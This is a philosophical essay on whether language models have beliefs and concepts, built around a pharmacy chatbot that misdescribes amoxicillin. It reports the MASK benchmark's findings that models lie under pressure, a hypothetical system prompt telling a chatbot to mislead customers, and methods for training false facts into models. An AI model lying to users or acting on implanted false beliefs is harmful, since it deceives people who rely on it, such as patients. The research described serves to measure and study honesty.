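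Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief itself. Nobody thinks a person's brain must store her beliefs about medicines and cities in the same format for them to count as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is a pragmatic requirement, and that a model which tracked truth in different ways in different domains would have beliefs in some sense. Other philosophers would reject the whole search for internal tags. Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on deep architecture.

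Finally, the model has to use the tags as one would use beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. If a researcher then shifts the tag on "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommends the newspaper instead, that would be evidence that the model uses the tag, much as in Harding's test.

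How a system uses a belief depends on its aims. A chatbot trying to mislead customers would also need accurate beliefs about the tablets, and would use them to write the opposite. If the engineer flipped its tag on "The tablets contain penicillin", its sentences might become true. So she can't predict how the output will change unless she also knows something about the chatbot's aims.

None of the four conditions concerns change over time, which might matter in the pharmacy conversation, where the chatbot's two sentences came three turns apart. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should replace her old probabilities P₀ with those same probabilities conditional on E, written P₁ = P₀(· | E). A believer's tag should therefore have flipped if the customer typed "amoxicillin" between the two sentences, and stayed the same if nothing relevant happened. Herrmann and Levinstein think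 it may be reasonable to demand some stability within a conversation, but they leave the question open.

### How truth probes work

Researchers look for these tags with truth probes. They feed a model many sentences that they know to be true or false, and for each one record the network's activity at some layer, usually at the last token. This gives them a long list of numbers, h. The simplest truth probe computes

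p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is a list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activity, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. To take an invented case with only two numbers, if h is (2, 1), w is (1, −0.5) and b is 0, the weighted sum is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. The probe never sees the sentence itself, only the activity it produced. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to infer whether someone believes a claim she is considering.

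A probe trained this way needs labels, and people can supply labels only where they know the answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that does without them. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains the probe to make the following quantity as small as possible:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises incoherence, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second penalises indecision. Let x⁺ be "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" and x⁻ be "Amoxicillin is not a penicillin":

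| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score of 0 by answering 0.5 to everything. The last two rows show that the method can't distinguish truth from falsehood on its own, because a probe whose answers are exactly reversed also scores 0. Someone has to check the probe against a few known facts to find out which output means "true".

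A deeper problem is that many things besides truth come in such pairs. A probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" will usually give a high value to one member of a pair and a low value to the other, and its total will be small. In the tablets example, the same would be true of a probe that tracks "the leaflet says this". Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence alone is too weak to pick out belief.

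### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe in an earlier paper. The labelled kind came from a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell, whose probes were impressively accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein report that on a set of common facts, adding sentences with "not" reduced accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. They also found the method of Burns and colleagues fragile when they rephrased sentences with negations.

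Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements they had been trained on. This could happen if a probe had learned only that "amoxicillin" and "penicillin" belong together. It would correctly mark "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" as true, but it would also mark "Amoxicillin is not a penicillin" as true. Tested only on negations, it would be wrong nearly every time. The chatbot's sentence to the customer was a negation, so a probe with this fault would be least reliable on the sentence she cares about.

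These results cast doubt on the probes more than on whether the models have beliefs, since a model could have beliefs that the probes missed. But the results do remove what had looked like direct evidence of belief, and they show that a high score on one set of sentences isn't enough to establish that a probe detects belief.

Later work has addressed some of these problems. Marks and Tegmark (2023), whose experiments Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, included negated and combined sentences from the start. They also tested whether a model used the supposed truth tag, by altering it and checking whether the model got worse at judging if statements were true. But the direction that separated true from false sometimes differed even between positive and negated sentences about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement. They also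 found that probes worked better at later layers as sentences became more complex, perhaps because a network has to evaluate A and B before it can evaluate "A and B". A method that specified where to look for each kind of sentence might still count as uniform. Even so, Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey reports the verdict that current methods don't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard.

### Contradicting a belief under pressure

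Researchers can also compare what a model says with what it believes without examining its internals. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked language models about the same fact twice, once with a reason to say something false and once without. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives without pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They count a statement as a lie if it differs from the model's belief and the model intends someone to accept it. This definition excludes honest mistakes, whereas many earlier so-called honesty tests only measured how many facts a model knew.

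Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4). A prompt written by a person puts the model in a situation where the truth would be inconvenient. Some prompts ask for disinformation or invented statistics, and some ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes another kind, in which the model's standing instructions privately give it the facts and encourage it to mislead the user. The pharmacy would have written a prompt of this kind if it had told the chatbot that the tablets were amoxicillin and that customers needn't know.

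The researchers then asked neutrally about the same fact three times, and added two indirect questions when the answer was yes or no. If the answers disagreed, the researchers recorded that the model had no belief. Another language model identified the answer each response amounted to, and a program compared the answers.

Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent, the lowest of the ten rates the paper lists. No model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60), so honesty is not just a matter of knowing more.

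These models are all old now, and the measure itself has limits. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can score well by dodging the question. The benchmark also ignores lies of omission, so a chatbot that left out the penicillin would pass. The definition of lying requires an intention to deceive, but the researchers didn't test for one. They relied on writing prompts in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody.

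MASK's most important limit is that both answers it compares are the model's outputs, so a sceptic can say it calls one output, the neutral answer, a belief. However, MASK counts the neutral answers only if they agree with one another and with the answers to indirect questions. That agreement is a fair reason to give them more weight than the answer under pressure, but a model that had only learned what people write in calm conditions would pass the same check.

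Experiments that alter the network's activity provide a little evidence about whether a model believes what it says. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026) describes adding a fixed pattern, derived to promote honesty, to the activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it wrote. The paper reports that this raised the share of honest answers on MASK from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, depending on the method. The gains were largest for well-known facts and for facts in the instructions. So the model could often produce the honest answer in the same situation where it had written a false one, as we would expect if it had the belief all along. But the added pattern might instead have made the model treat every prompt as a plain question, which would explain the same numbers.

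### Implanting false beliefs

A probe that detects truth and a probe that detects what the model takes to be true will give the same results as long as the model is right. To tell them apart, we need false claims that the model believes. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained false facts into models and tested how deeply the models believed them.

Their most successful method was to train the target model on many documents, written by a language model, that took the false fact for granted. They compared this with stating the fact in the prompt and with editing the network directly. By their criteria, a deeply held fact should affect the model's answers to questions several steps removed from it, survive scrutiny, and produce probe results much like those for the model's genuine knowledge. Training on documents often produced such facts, while prompting and direct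 editing did not. However, false facts that clashed with basic knowledge of the world remained fragile even after this training, and probes could still distinguish them from real ones.

If the pharmacy's engineer did this with the false claim that a certain brand of amoxicillin contains no penicillin, she could do more than ask the chatbot about the brand. She could check whether it suggested the brand to an allergic customer, left it off a list of medicines to recall after a penicillin scare, or miscounted the penicillins in stock. A model that had only memorised a sentence would repeat it but still get the list and the count right.

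This kind of test measures depth by comparison, so it can show that a model holds an implanted fact in much the same way as it holds the fact that Paris is in France. Someone who doubts that the model believes anything about Paris can accept that result and conclude that neither state is a belief. The probing part of the test also has the weaknesses of truth probes. But the answers to questions several steps removed from the implanted fact are harder for the sceptic to dismiss, because a state that changes recommendations, lists and sums in the right direction has most of the effects expected of a belief.

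### Whether the belief has an owner

An actor who plays a pharmacist and says "These contain no penicillin" doesn't believe it, and no pharmacist exists to believe it either. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks chatbots are in a similar position. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two colleagues described a chatbot as playing a character, or as keeping many possible characters in play at once. They compared this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object but needn't have settled on one. If the user asks for the answer, then returns to the same point and asks again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

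Shanahan's earlier essay, *Talking about Large Language Models*, gives a related reason for doubt. We ordinarily ascribe beliefs to creatures that interact with the world and can check their beliefs against it. A language model on its own cannot do this. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more apt when the model is part of a larger system with tools, cameras or a robot body.

One answer is to ascribe the belief to the network rather than to the character it plays. The network needs the same information about which drugs are penicillins whether it plays an honest pharmacist or a dishonest one. If researchers found a single state that carried this information whichever character was speaking, it would be a good candidate for what the model takes to be true. The results on MASK fit this picture, since the same model often answers accurately once the pressure is removed. But the state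 might track only what is true in the current scene, just as an author keeps track of which of her characters' lines are false within the story. Researchers would therefore have to check that it tracks the facts about real drugs.

Another answer is to attribute the belief to the character and accept that it is a thin sort of believer. This works better for the tablets than for twenty questions, where nothing in the text so far determines the object. The pharmacy conversation includes the database entry, and any character that could use it should reach the same answer. The engineer can test this by returning to the point just before the chatbot answered and generating the reply a hundred times. If it wrote "amoxicillin" ninety-eight times, it would make sense to say that the character had a view. If it wrote "amoxicillin" sixty times and "ibuprofen" forty times, with equal assurance, then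 no one in the conversation believed either answer.

### Answers that shift with the prompt

Language models can change their answers when a question is reworded slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires. If a chatbot calls some tablets safe when a customer asks "Are these safe for me?" but unsafe when she asks "Should I avoid these?", neither answer seems to express a belief.

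They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent created in a chess session would want to win, while one created to write poems would have no interest in chess. This explains why a model can be so competent within a session yet change so much between sessions. It also makes the beliefs short-lived. A customer who asked the same question on Monday and Tuesday would be consulting two believers, and she couldn't treat their agreement as a sign that either had a lasting opinion. This reply also doesn't explain the chatbot's original contradiction, because both sentences came from the same session.

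The other reply is that the model has stable beliefs but doesn't always state them. A model might have a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, and write whatever serves that aim. Changing answers would then be evidence of lying, not of having no beliefs. MASK gives this some support, since it found many cases in which a model answered consistently when asked neutrally and differently under pressure. Without neutral answers for comparison, though, this reply could explain away any inconsistency. Ren and colleagues avoided this by recording "no belief" whenever the neutral answers disagreed.

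Since those replies appeared, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks have provided better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a goal into steps, write code across several files, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file, looks there, and changes its mind. A system whose view of the code shifted with every change of wording couldn't do this for long. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open. The agents take their goals from a user, many start each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour results from pretraining, later training and instructions, which may conflict.

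### Degrees of confidence

Researchers often say how confident a model is, as well as what it believes. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers mean these statements about confidence literally. They also argue that models may well have degrees of confidence, which philosophers call credences, but that the usual ways of measuring them could be giving false results.

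The simplest way to find out a chatbot's credence in a claim is to ask how sure it is, but no single report can be relied on to match the credence, even if it has one. A chatbot picks each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so if it writes that it is 75 per cent sure that the tablets are amoxicillin, it might equally have written 90 per cent on another draw.

A second method is to ask many times and count. If the chatbot answers "amoxicillin" in 95 trials out of 100, its credence is supposedly about 0.95. However, the count depends on a setting called the temperature, T, which the user chooses. The network gives each possible token a score x, and turns the scores into probabilities by

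pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Suppose "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 0, and no other token matters. The chatbot will write "yes" 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 98 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 2. The network is the same each time, and a belief shouldn't depend on a setting that somebody else chooses. Keeling and Street accept that this can be solved by using the temperature from training (typically 1) and sampling from the full range of tokens. But they add that nobody has explained why these frequencies should reflect credences at all.

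The third method reads the probability of "yes" directly, without a lottery. But this is the probability of a word, while a credence concerns a claim. The chatbot could also affirm the claim with "sure" or "absolutely", so we should add their probabilities. It also gives some probability to irrelevant words, so we might divide the total for all the ways of saying yes by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. But this leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. If "yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" has 12 per cent, there is no obvious way to combine them into one number. The probabilities also change with the wording of the question, even between "Are these amoxicillin?" and "Is it true that these are amoxicillin?", which mean the same thing.

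Defenders of these measurements can point out that people's beliefs are hard to measure too. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), a sketch of an academic seminar, a speaker makes this reply to a listener who objects to the word "beliefs", citing a large body of research on how the beliefs one gets from people depend on how one asks. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect measure, but it gives no reason to think that any of the three methods tracks a credence even roughly, which is what Keeling and Street find missing. With people, we have independent grounds for thinking that the credences exist.

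Their criticism weakens the case for exact credences more than the case for belief. The chatbot might treat the tablets as amoxicillin in everything it does, even if nobody could say whether its credence was 0.8 or 0.95. The pharmacy may not need a credence either. It could find a calibrated score, where about 80 per cent of the answers scored at 80 per cent are right, and send every answer that scores below some threshold to a human pharmacist. A useful score would not show that the model was confident of anything, because a model could be calibrated just by imitating someone who is.

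### Whether belief requires a norm

Better evidence could answer all the objections so far. Some philosophers think that no evidence of this kind would be enough, because belief is by nature subject to a norm that can't apply to a language model. Bernard Williams summed up this norm by saying that beliefs aim at truth.

Camila Hernandez Flowerman sorts views of belief into three groups: those on which there are no norms of belief; those on which a norm exists only in a thin sense, as part of the concept of belief; and those on which the norm is more substantial. She argues that if any view in the second or third group is right, then language models, given their structure, can't have beliefs or intentions. Her argument doesn't apply if a view in the first group is right. A philosopher in that group might say that a customer with an allergy has good reason to want true beliefs about her tablets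 because false ones could hurt her, not because belief has a norm of its own.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw a more specific argument from Grace Helton's work. Someone believes a claim only if she ought to give it up when faced with strong evidence against it, and she ought to give it up only if she can. So a system that can't change its mind has no beliefs. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so one might infer that it can't change its mind.

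Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. A model often does better on a task after a user gives it a few examples, and one study found that this kind of learning resembles Bayesian inference in many ways. If the customer types in the name on the box, the chatbot can stop calling the tablets penicillin-free. It loses this information before the next conversation, but people forget things too.

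The reply covers only part of what the model seems to believe. What the chatbot learns about this box can change during the conversation. Its general information, such as that amoxicillin is a penicillin, is stored in the weights, and customers can't change it there. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a defender of Helton's argument could count the states that are active in a conversation as beliefs, and the stored ones as representations that guide the model without being subject to the norm. In the pharmacy case, it would be odd if the stored information didn't count as belief, since it is the most stable information the chatbot has.

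Helton's principle also makes the ability to change one's mind necessary for belief but not sufficient. A thermostat changes its state when the room warms up, but nobody thinks it is obliged to. To answer the argument fully, a defender of machine belief would have to show that the chatbot ought to withdraw its first sentence when it reads "amoxicillin" on the customer's screen, or deny that belief involves any such obligation.

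## What it takes to share a concept

Suppose the chatbot did believe its first sentence, that the tablets contain no penicillin-type antibiotic. If its concept of a penicillin covers only drugs with "penicillin" in their names, then its belief about the amoxicillin was true, and the danger to the customer came from the difference between its concept and hers. To find out whether their concepts differed, we need to know what it takes for two thinkers to share a concept.

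### Reference, cognitive significance and conception

Butlin, who argued that pure text predictors represent only text because of their function, distinguishes three ways concepts can match. One is by having the same reference, which means picking out the same thing. The customer's concept PENICILLIN and a pharmacologist's match in this way because both apply to the same class of drugs.

Two concepts can have the same reference but differ in cognitive significance. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are two names for one drug, but a traveller who doesn't know this can be sure that she has packed paracetamol and still wonder whether she has any acetaminophen. Her two concepts differ in cognitive significance because it isn't obvious to her that they are about the same thing. The puzzle goes back to Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that people had to discover that the morning star is the evening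 star.

A mismatch of this kind can also cause misunderstanding between people. In a case from the philosopher Brian Loar, two people are watching a man being interviewed on television. They also see him on the train every morning, but haven't realised he is the same man. One says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on television, and the other thinks she means the man on the train. The listener has misunderstood her, even though they are both thinking of the same man.

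A conception is the body of information a thinker associates with a concept. The pharmacologist knows that penicillins stop bacteria from building their cell walls, and she can list the drugs in the class. The customer knows that penicillin is an antibiotic and that it gives her a rash. Their conceptions have little in common, but they can still share the concept. If the customer says that penicillin cures flu and the pharmacologist says that it doesn't, they disagree, and they can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing. If every difference in conception meant a different concept, they would be talking about different things, and nobody could learn about penicillin from an expert.

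So the chatbot can associate different information with "penicillin" than the customer does, and she would be better off if it knew more. But she needs to be able to take its words at face value. The philosopher Simon Prosser points out that when someone tells us beech trees are native to the UK, we draw conclusions about beeches without first working out what the speaker means by "beech". The customer reads the chatbot's sentence the same way. If its concept doesn't match hers, she is making a mistake in reading it that way, even if everything the chatbot believes is true.

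A chatbot that leaves amoxicillin out could also share the customer's concept but be wrong about what falls under it. She might not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin either. The two possibilities are equally dangerous for her, but they call for different repairs. If the chatbot shares our concept, it is wrong about amoxicillin, and telling it that amoxicillin is a penicillin should correct it. If it has a concept of its own, it isn't wrong about the drug, and it needs to learn what other people mean by "penicillin".

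### The generality constraint

We should ask whether the chatbot has any concepts before we ask whether it has ours. The rough test of recombination comes from Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he called it the generality constraint. Under this constraint, a thinker who can think that *a* is F and *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and *b* is F. Evans's reason was that thinking "these tablets are amoxicillin" uses two separate abilities, one for thinking about the tablets and one for thinking of something as amoxicillin. If the abilities are separate, a thinker should be able to use each without the other.

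Concepts greatly reduce how much a thinker has to learn. If a pharmacy has 50 products and 40 possible ingredients, there are 50 × 40 = 2,000 thoughts of the form "this product contains that ingredient". A thinker with concepts can form them all from 90 reusable parts and a way of combining them, whereas a system without concepts would need a separate state for each.

The constraint is about thoughts, so a chatbot doesn't meet it just by writing every combination. Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weak way of meeting it from a stronger one. An animal that can represent a green fruit and a blue bug meets it only weakly if it could represent a blue fruit on seeing one, but couldn't do anything useful with that representation. A thinker meets it more fully if she can form new combinations without being prompted by what is in front of her. If a customer mentioned getting a rash after taking some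 syrup, the pharmacy's chatbot would do this by considering, unprompted, whether the syrup contained amoxicillin and asking to see the label.

Millière and Buckner describe a test for recombination in which researchers train a network on an artificial language but hold back certain combinations, so that it can't have memorised them. Standard networks do almost perfectly when a familiar word appears in a new place within a familiar structure. In a 2022 study they failed almost completely when the structure was new, for example when phrases were nested more deeply than in training. Later work traced part of this failure to quirks in how the benchmark represented sentences, and networks improved a good deal once researchers removed those quirks.

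According to Millière and Buckner, a 2023 study found that language models doing certain tasks tag an item and its attribute with matching vectors, called binding IDs. If the pharmacy's chatbot worked this way, "tablets" and "amoxicillin" would carry one tag and "syrup" and "ibuprofen" another, and swapping the tags would give the opposite pairing. This is the kind of mechanism Evans's constraint requires. However, the evidence comes from narrow tasks and doesn't show which concepts the models have.

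### Borrowing concepts from a community

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he knew nothing that would distinguish an elm from a beech. He thought of both as deciduous trees. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong. He relied on other English speakers who could tell the trees apart, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour.

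In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), Tyler Burge extended Putnam's idea from the meanings of words to thoughts. He imagined a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists for years. The patient tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh. We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis.

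Burge then imagined the same patient in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including some in the thigh. The patient's body, experiences and habits of speech are the same, but now his belief about his thigh can be true, and it isn't a belief about arthritis as we understand it. If so, the concept a person has depends partly on how other people use a word, a view called social externalism.

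A speaker can have a concept that she only half understands if she gets it from a community whose word she uses. Butlin applies this idea to chatbots. They use our words, and their lack of perception can be treated as another kind of incomplete understanding, so they may share our concepts, however strange their conceptions are.

The argument works only if the chatbot already has some concept to go with the word. Burge's patient is clearly a thinker, and social externalism explains which concept he has, but not how something without thoughts could acquire them. For this reason Butlin extends the argument to chatbots whose jobs concern the world but not to pure text predictors. Søgaard objects to drawing the line there. Suppose a pretrained model were already so good that training it as a chatbot changed none of its weights. The predictor and the chatbot would then be identical, yet only the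 chatbot would count as understanding words that refer to things. Functional theorists already accept that identical systems can differ because of their histories, but the result is more awkward for models because developers constantly copy them.

A different worry concerns concepts of sensations. A medical chatbot might know all the causes and treatments of headaches without ever having had one, whereas people usually have headaches without knowing all this. Some philosophers think there are phenomenal concepts, which only someone who has had the relevant experience can possess. The standard illustration is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a colour scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Derek Ball replied that Mary can already use the word "red" as other people do, and so has the concept RED. Even if people outside the room have a further concept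 that she lacks, hers seems to be enough to understand "Rashes are typically red." Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, wrote books and plainly understood English.

### Whether copying amounts to deferring

Burge's patient uses the word "arthritis" as other people do, and he also treats the doctor's use as a standard that his own can fail to meet. When the doctor corrects him, he doesn't reply that "arthritis" is simply his name for whatever he has. A recording of the patient would reproduce his words exactly, but without this deference to the doctor.

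Training teaches a chatbot to copy how people use words, including their common mistakes. A person who defers to experts would side with the pharmacologists once she learned that they disagreed with the majority. So a chatbot's having learned its words from us does not show that it defers to us. To find out whether it does, we have to look at how it responds to correction.

Butlin expects useful chatbots to respond well to correction. He imagines one that has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin, and so calls a drawing in marker pen a tattoo. When the user corrects it, it should stop using the word that way. He thinks designers have reason to want this, because a medical chatbot that kept using words in its own way would do its job badly.

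Current models can change how they use a word when told to. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on 1,244 items that assigned a new meaning to a familiar expression. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 per cent. Without the new definition, both GPT models used the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time.

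This meets part of the requirement for deference, since a system that never changed how it used words in response to what it was told couldn't defer to anyone. But deferring also involves choosing whom to believe. Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that amoxicillin isn't a penicillin, but a drug reference lists it as one. A speaker who defers to experts follows the reference. A chatbot that followed whichever came last would be complying with instructions, and its concept would have no stable connection to the pharmacologists'. The engineer could test this by varying who makes the correction and whether it is right. She should also check whether an accepted correction changes which tablets the chatbot recommends as well as what it calls them.

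Some versions of social externalism require less than deference. Laura and François Schroeter hold that thinkers share a concept when they belong to one tradition of using a word and treat its uses as obviously about the same thing. Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan hold that a concept's content depends on what the thinker uses it to track, and that a thinker can track things through other people's reports. On their view, a chatbot's state could come to be about headaches if it reliably became active when users reported headaches, even if the chatbot had no attitude towards experts. These theories make it easier for chatbots to share our concepts, but they still require more than copied text. For Fodor and Millikan, for instance, the state must actually track headaches.

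### Concepts fixed by their relations

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill took a different approach in 2022, which Millière and Buckner describe. They argued that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, a view called conceptual role semantics. We understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machines exist, through its connections with concepts such as ENERGY, MACHINE and IMPOSSIBLE. People use these connections when they write, so a model trained on their text could learn them without encountering the things themselves. On this view, the chatbot could have the concept PENICILLIN by connecting it in the right way to ANTIBIOTIC, ALLERGY and AMOXICILLIN.

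But no two people have quite the same connections. If a concept's whole role determines its identity, the pharmacologist and the customer don't share PENICILLIN, and the pharmacologist changes her own concept whenever she reads a new study. A defender of this view could reply that only some connections matter, but would then have to say which ones. Another reply is that concepts are shared to a degree, which has the odd result that a well-trained chatbot might share the pharmacologist's concept of penicillin more fully than the customer does.

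Putnam's elm and beech example raises a further difficulty. Apart from the words, ELM and BEECH had the same connections in his mind, yet they referred to different trees. So the connections within one mind don't always determine what a concept refers to. A defender can widen the role to include a speaker's connections with people who know the difference, but that brings back social externalism. Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block's earlier version of the theory also included links to perception and action. They also note that it isn't clear whether statistical relations among words amount to the inferences the theory needs.

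Relations may still carry more information about the world than this suggests. Models of different languages arrange their words in such similar patterns that researchers can line up an English pattern with a German one without a dictionary, so that "dog" ends up near "Hund". Søgaard argues that this wouldn't work if the models had learned only relations within one language. He calls the result weak reference, because it links a model's concepts to another representation of the world and not to the world itself. He thinks a model's internal structure naturally fixes some concepts, such as colours, while communication with other speakers fixes others, such as proper names. That seems right for the pharmacy too. A model might work out from patterns in its text which drugs resemble one another, but only the manufacturer's decision makes "Augmentin" the name of a particular product.

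### Grue

Two people can agree on every case so far and still have different concepts. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who used "green" to mean grue would have agreed with us about all of them, but would expect emeralds first examined after *t* to be blue.

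Goodman's problem of induction was to explain why our past observations support "All emeralds are green" and not "All emeralds are grue". The same problem applies to testing for shared concepts. Suppose the chatbot's word "penicillin-type" covered every penicillin in the engineer's tests but left out any brand launched next year. The chatbot would pass all her tests and still be wrong about the first new brand. However many tests she added, some other concept would fit them all and differ from hers elsewhere.

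We seldom worry about this with people, because they tend to generalise in similar ways. A child who learns "green" from a few leaves and a frog will apply it to new green things, and children don't learn "grue" instead. Goodman's answer was that "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions, while "grue" has none. Our text contains that record, which gives some reason, though not a strong one, to expect a network trained on it to generalise as we do. The network could still classify things by features that no word in the text picks out.

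This worry is about local differences and doesn't require the machine to think in an entirely alien way. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, criticises M. Beatrice Fazi's idea that a language model builds its own self-contained world. He draws on Donald Davidson, who argued that we could make no sense of a system of concepts too different from ours to translate. If Davidson was right, we can identify a difference between us and the machine over amoxicillin only if we broadly agree about drugs.

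### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn a worry much like Goodman's into an experiment. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as a correct use (1) or an incorrect one (0), and they write f* for the right interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore catch all the usual mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone, S. A model has "potemkin understanding" if

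f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

A model can pass the exam and still misunderstand the concept. The exam is a reliable test for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time, but often failed to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, they had an overall failure score of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, which is an error rate of about 28 per cent. They failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example under certain constraints, and just as often when asked to edit one. In the best-known case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem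 with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

A model with a stable concept of its own, as in the grue case, should at least recognise its own examples. The researchers checked this by asking models to produce an example or a non-example and then asking them, in a separate query, which it was. On average, models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time (an inconsistency score of 0.22, where 1 is again no better than chance). The rate was about 32 per cent for GPT-4o but less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. GPT-4o's results look more like an unstable concept than a stable but different one.

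The claim that no human would make such mistakes has less support. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues compared their models with people only by selecting failures that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Without human scores, we can't say how much of the 40 per cent is specific to machines. Some failures may also have little to do with concepts. A model never hears the words it writes, so it might know what a rhyme scheme is and still misjudge a rhyme, just as models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

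All the models in that study are now old, but a similar gap has been found since. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use that information to predict or judge her behaviour. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on the second task. A Llama model identified the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. On another benchmark the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model was better at applying the information than at recognising it. So a model can answer correctly about a concept and still fail to use it, but how often this happens depends on the model and the task.

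The pharmacy should test the chatbot on the task it will perform. The chatbot may define "penicillin-type antibiotic" perfectly and still fail to apply the definition to a box of Augmentin. On Burge's view, this wouldn't show that it lacked the concept, since his patient had the concept ARTHRITIS and still misapplied it. But a doctor could understand the patient's error and correct it in a sentence. If a chatbot's errors follow no pattern, correcting one gives no assurance that it won't make others.

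### Comparing how people and models organise concepts

Other researchers compare whole systems of concepts. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used three classic psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, rating, for instance, how good an example of a bird a robin is. The researchers took the vectors that more than 40 models assign to the same words, used an algorithm to group nearby vectors, and compared these groups with the human categories. They scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

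At the best layer, models scored about 0.55 on average, so they broadly divide things into categories as people do. They did much worse at matching people's judgments within a category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does if a model's vectors reflect this. For most models, the rank correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

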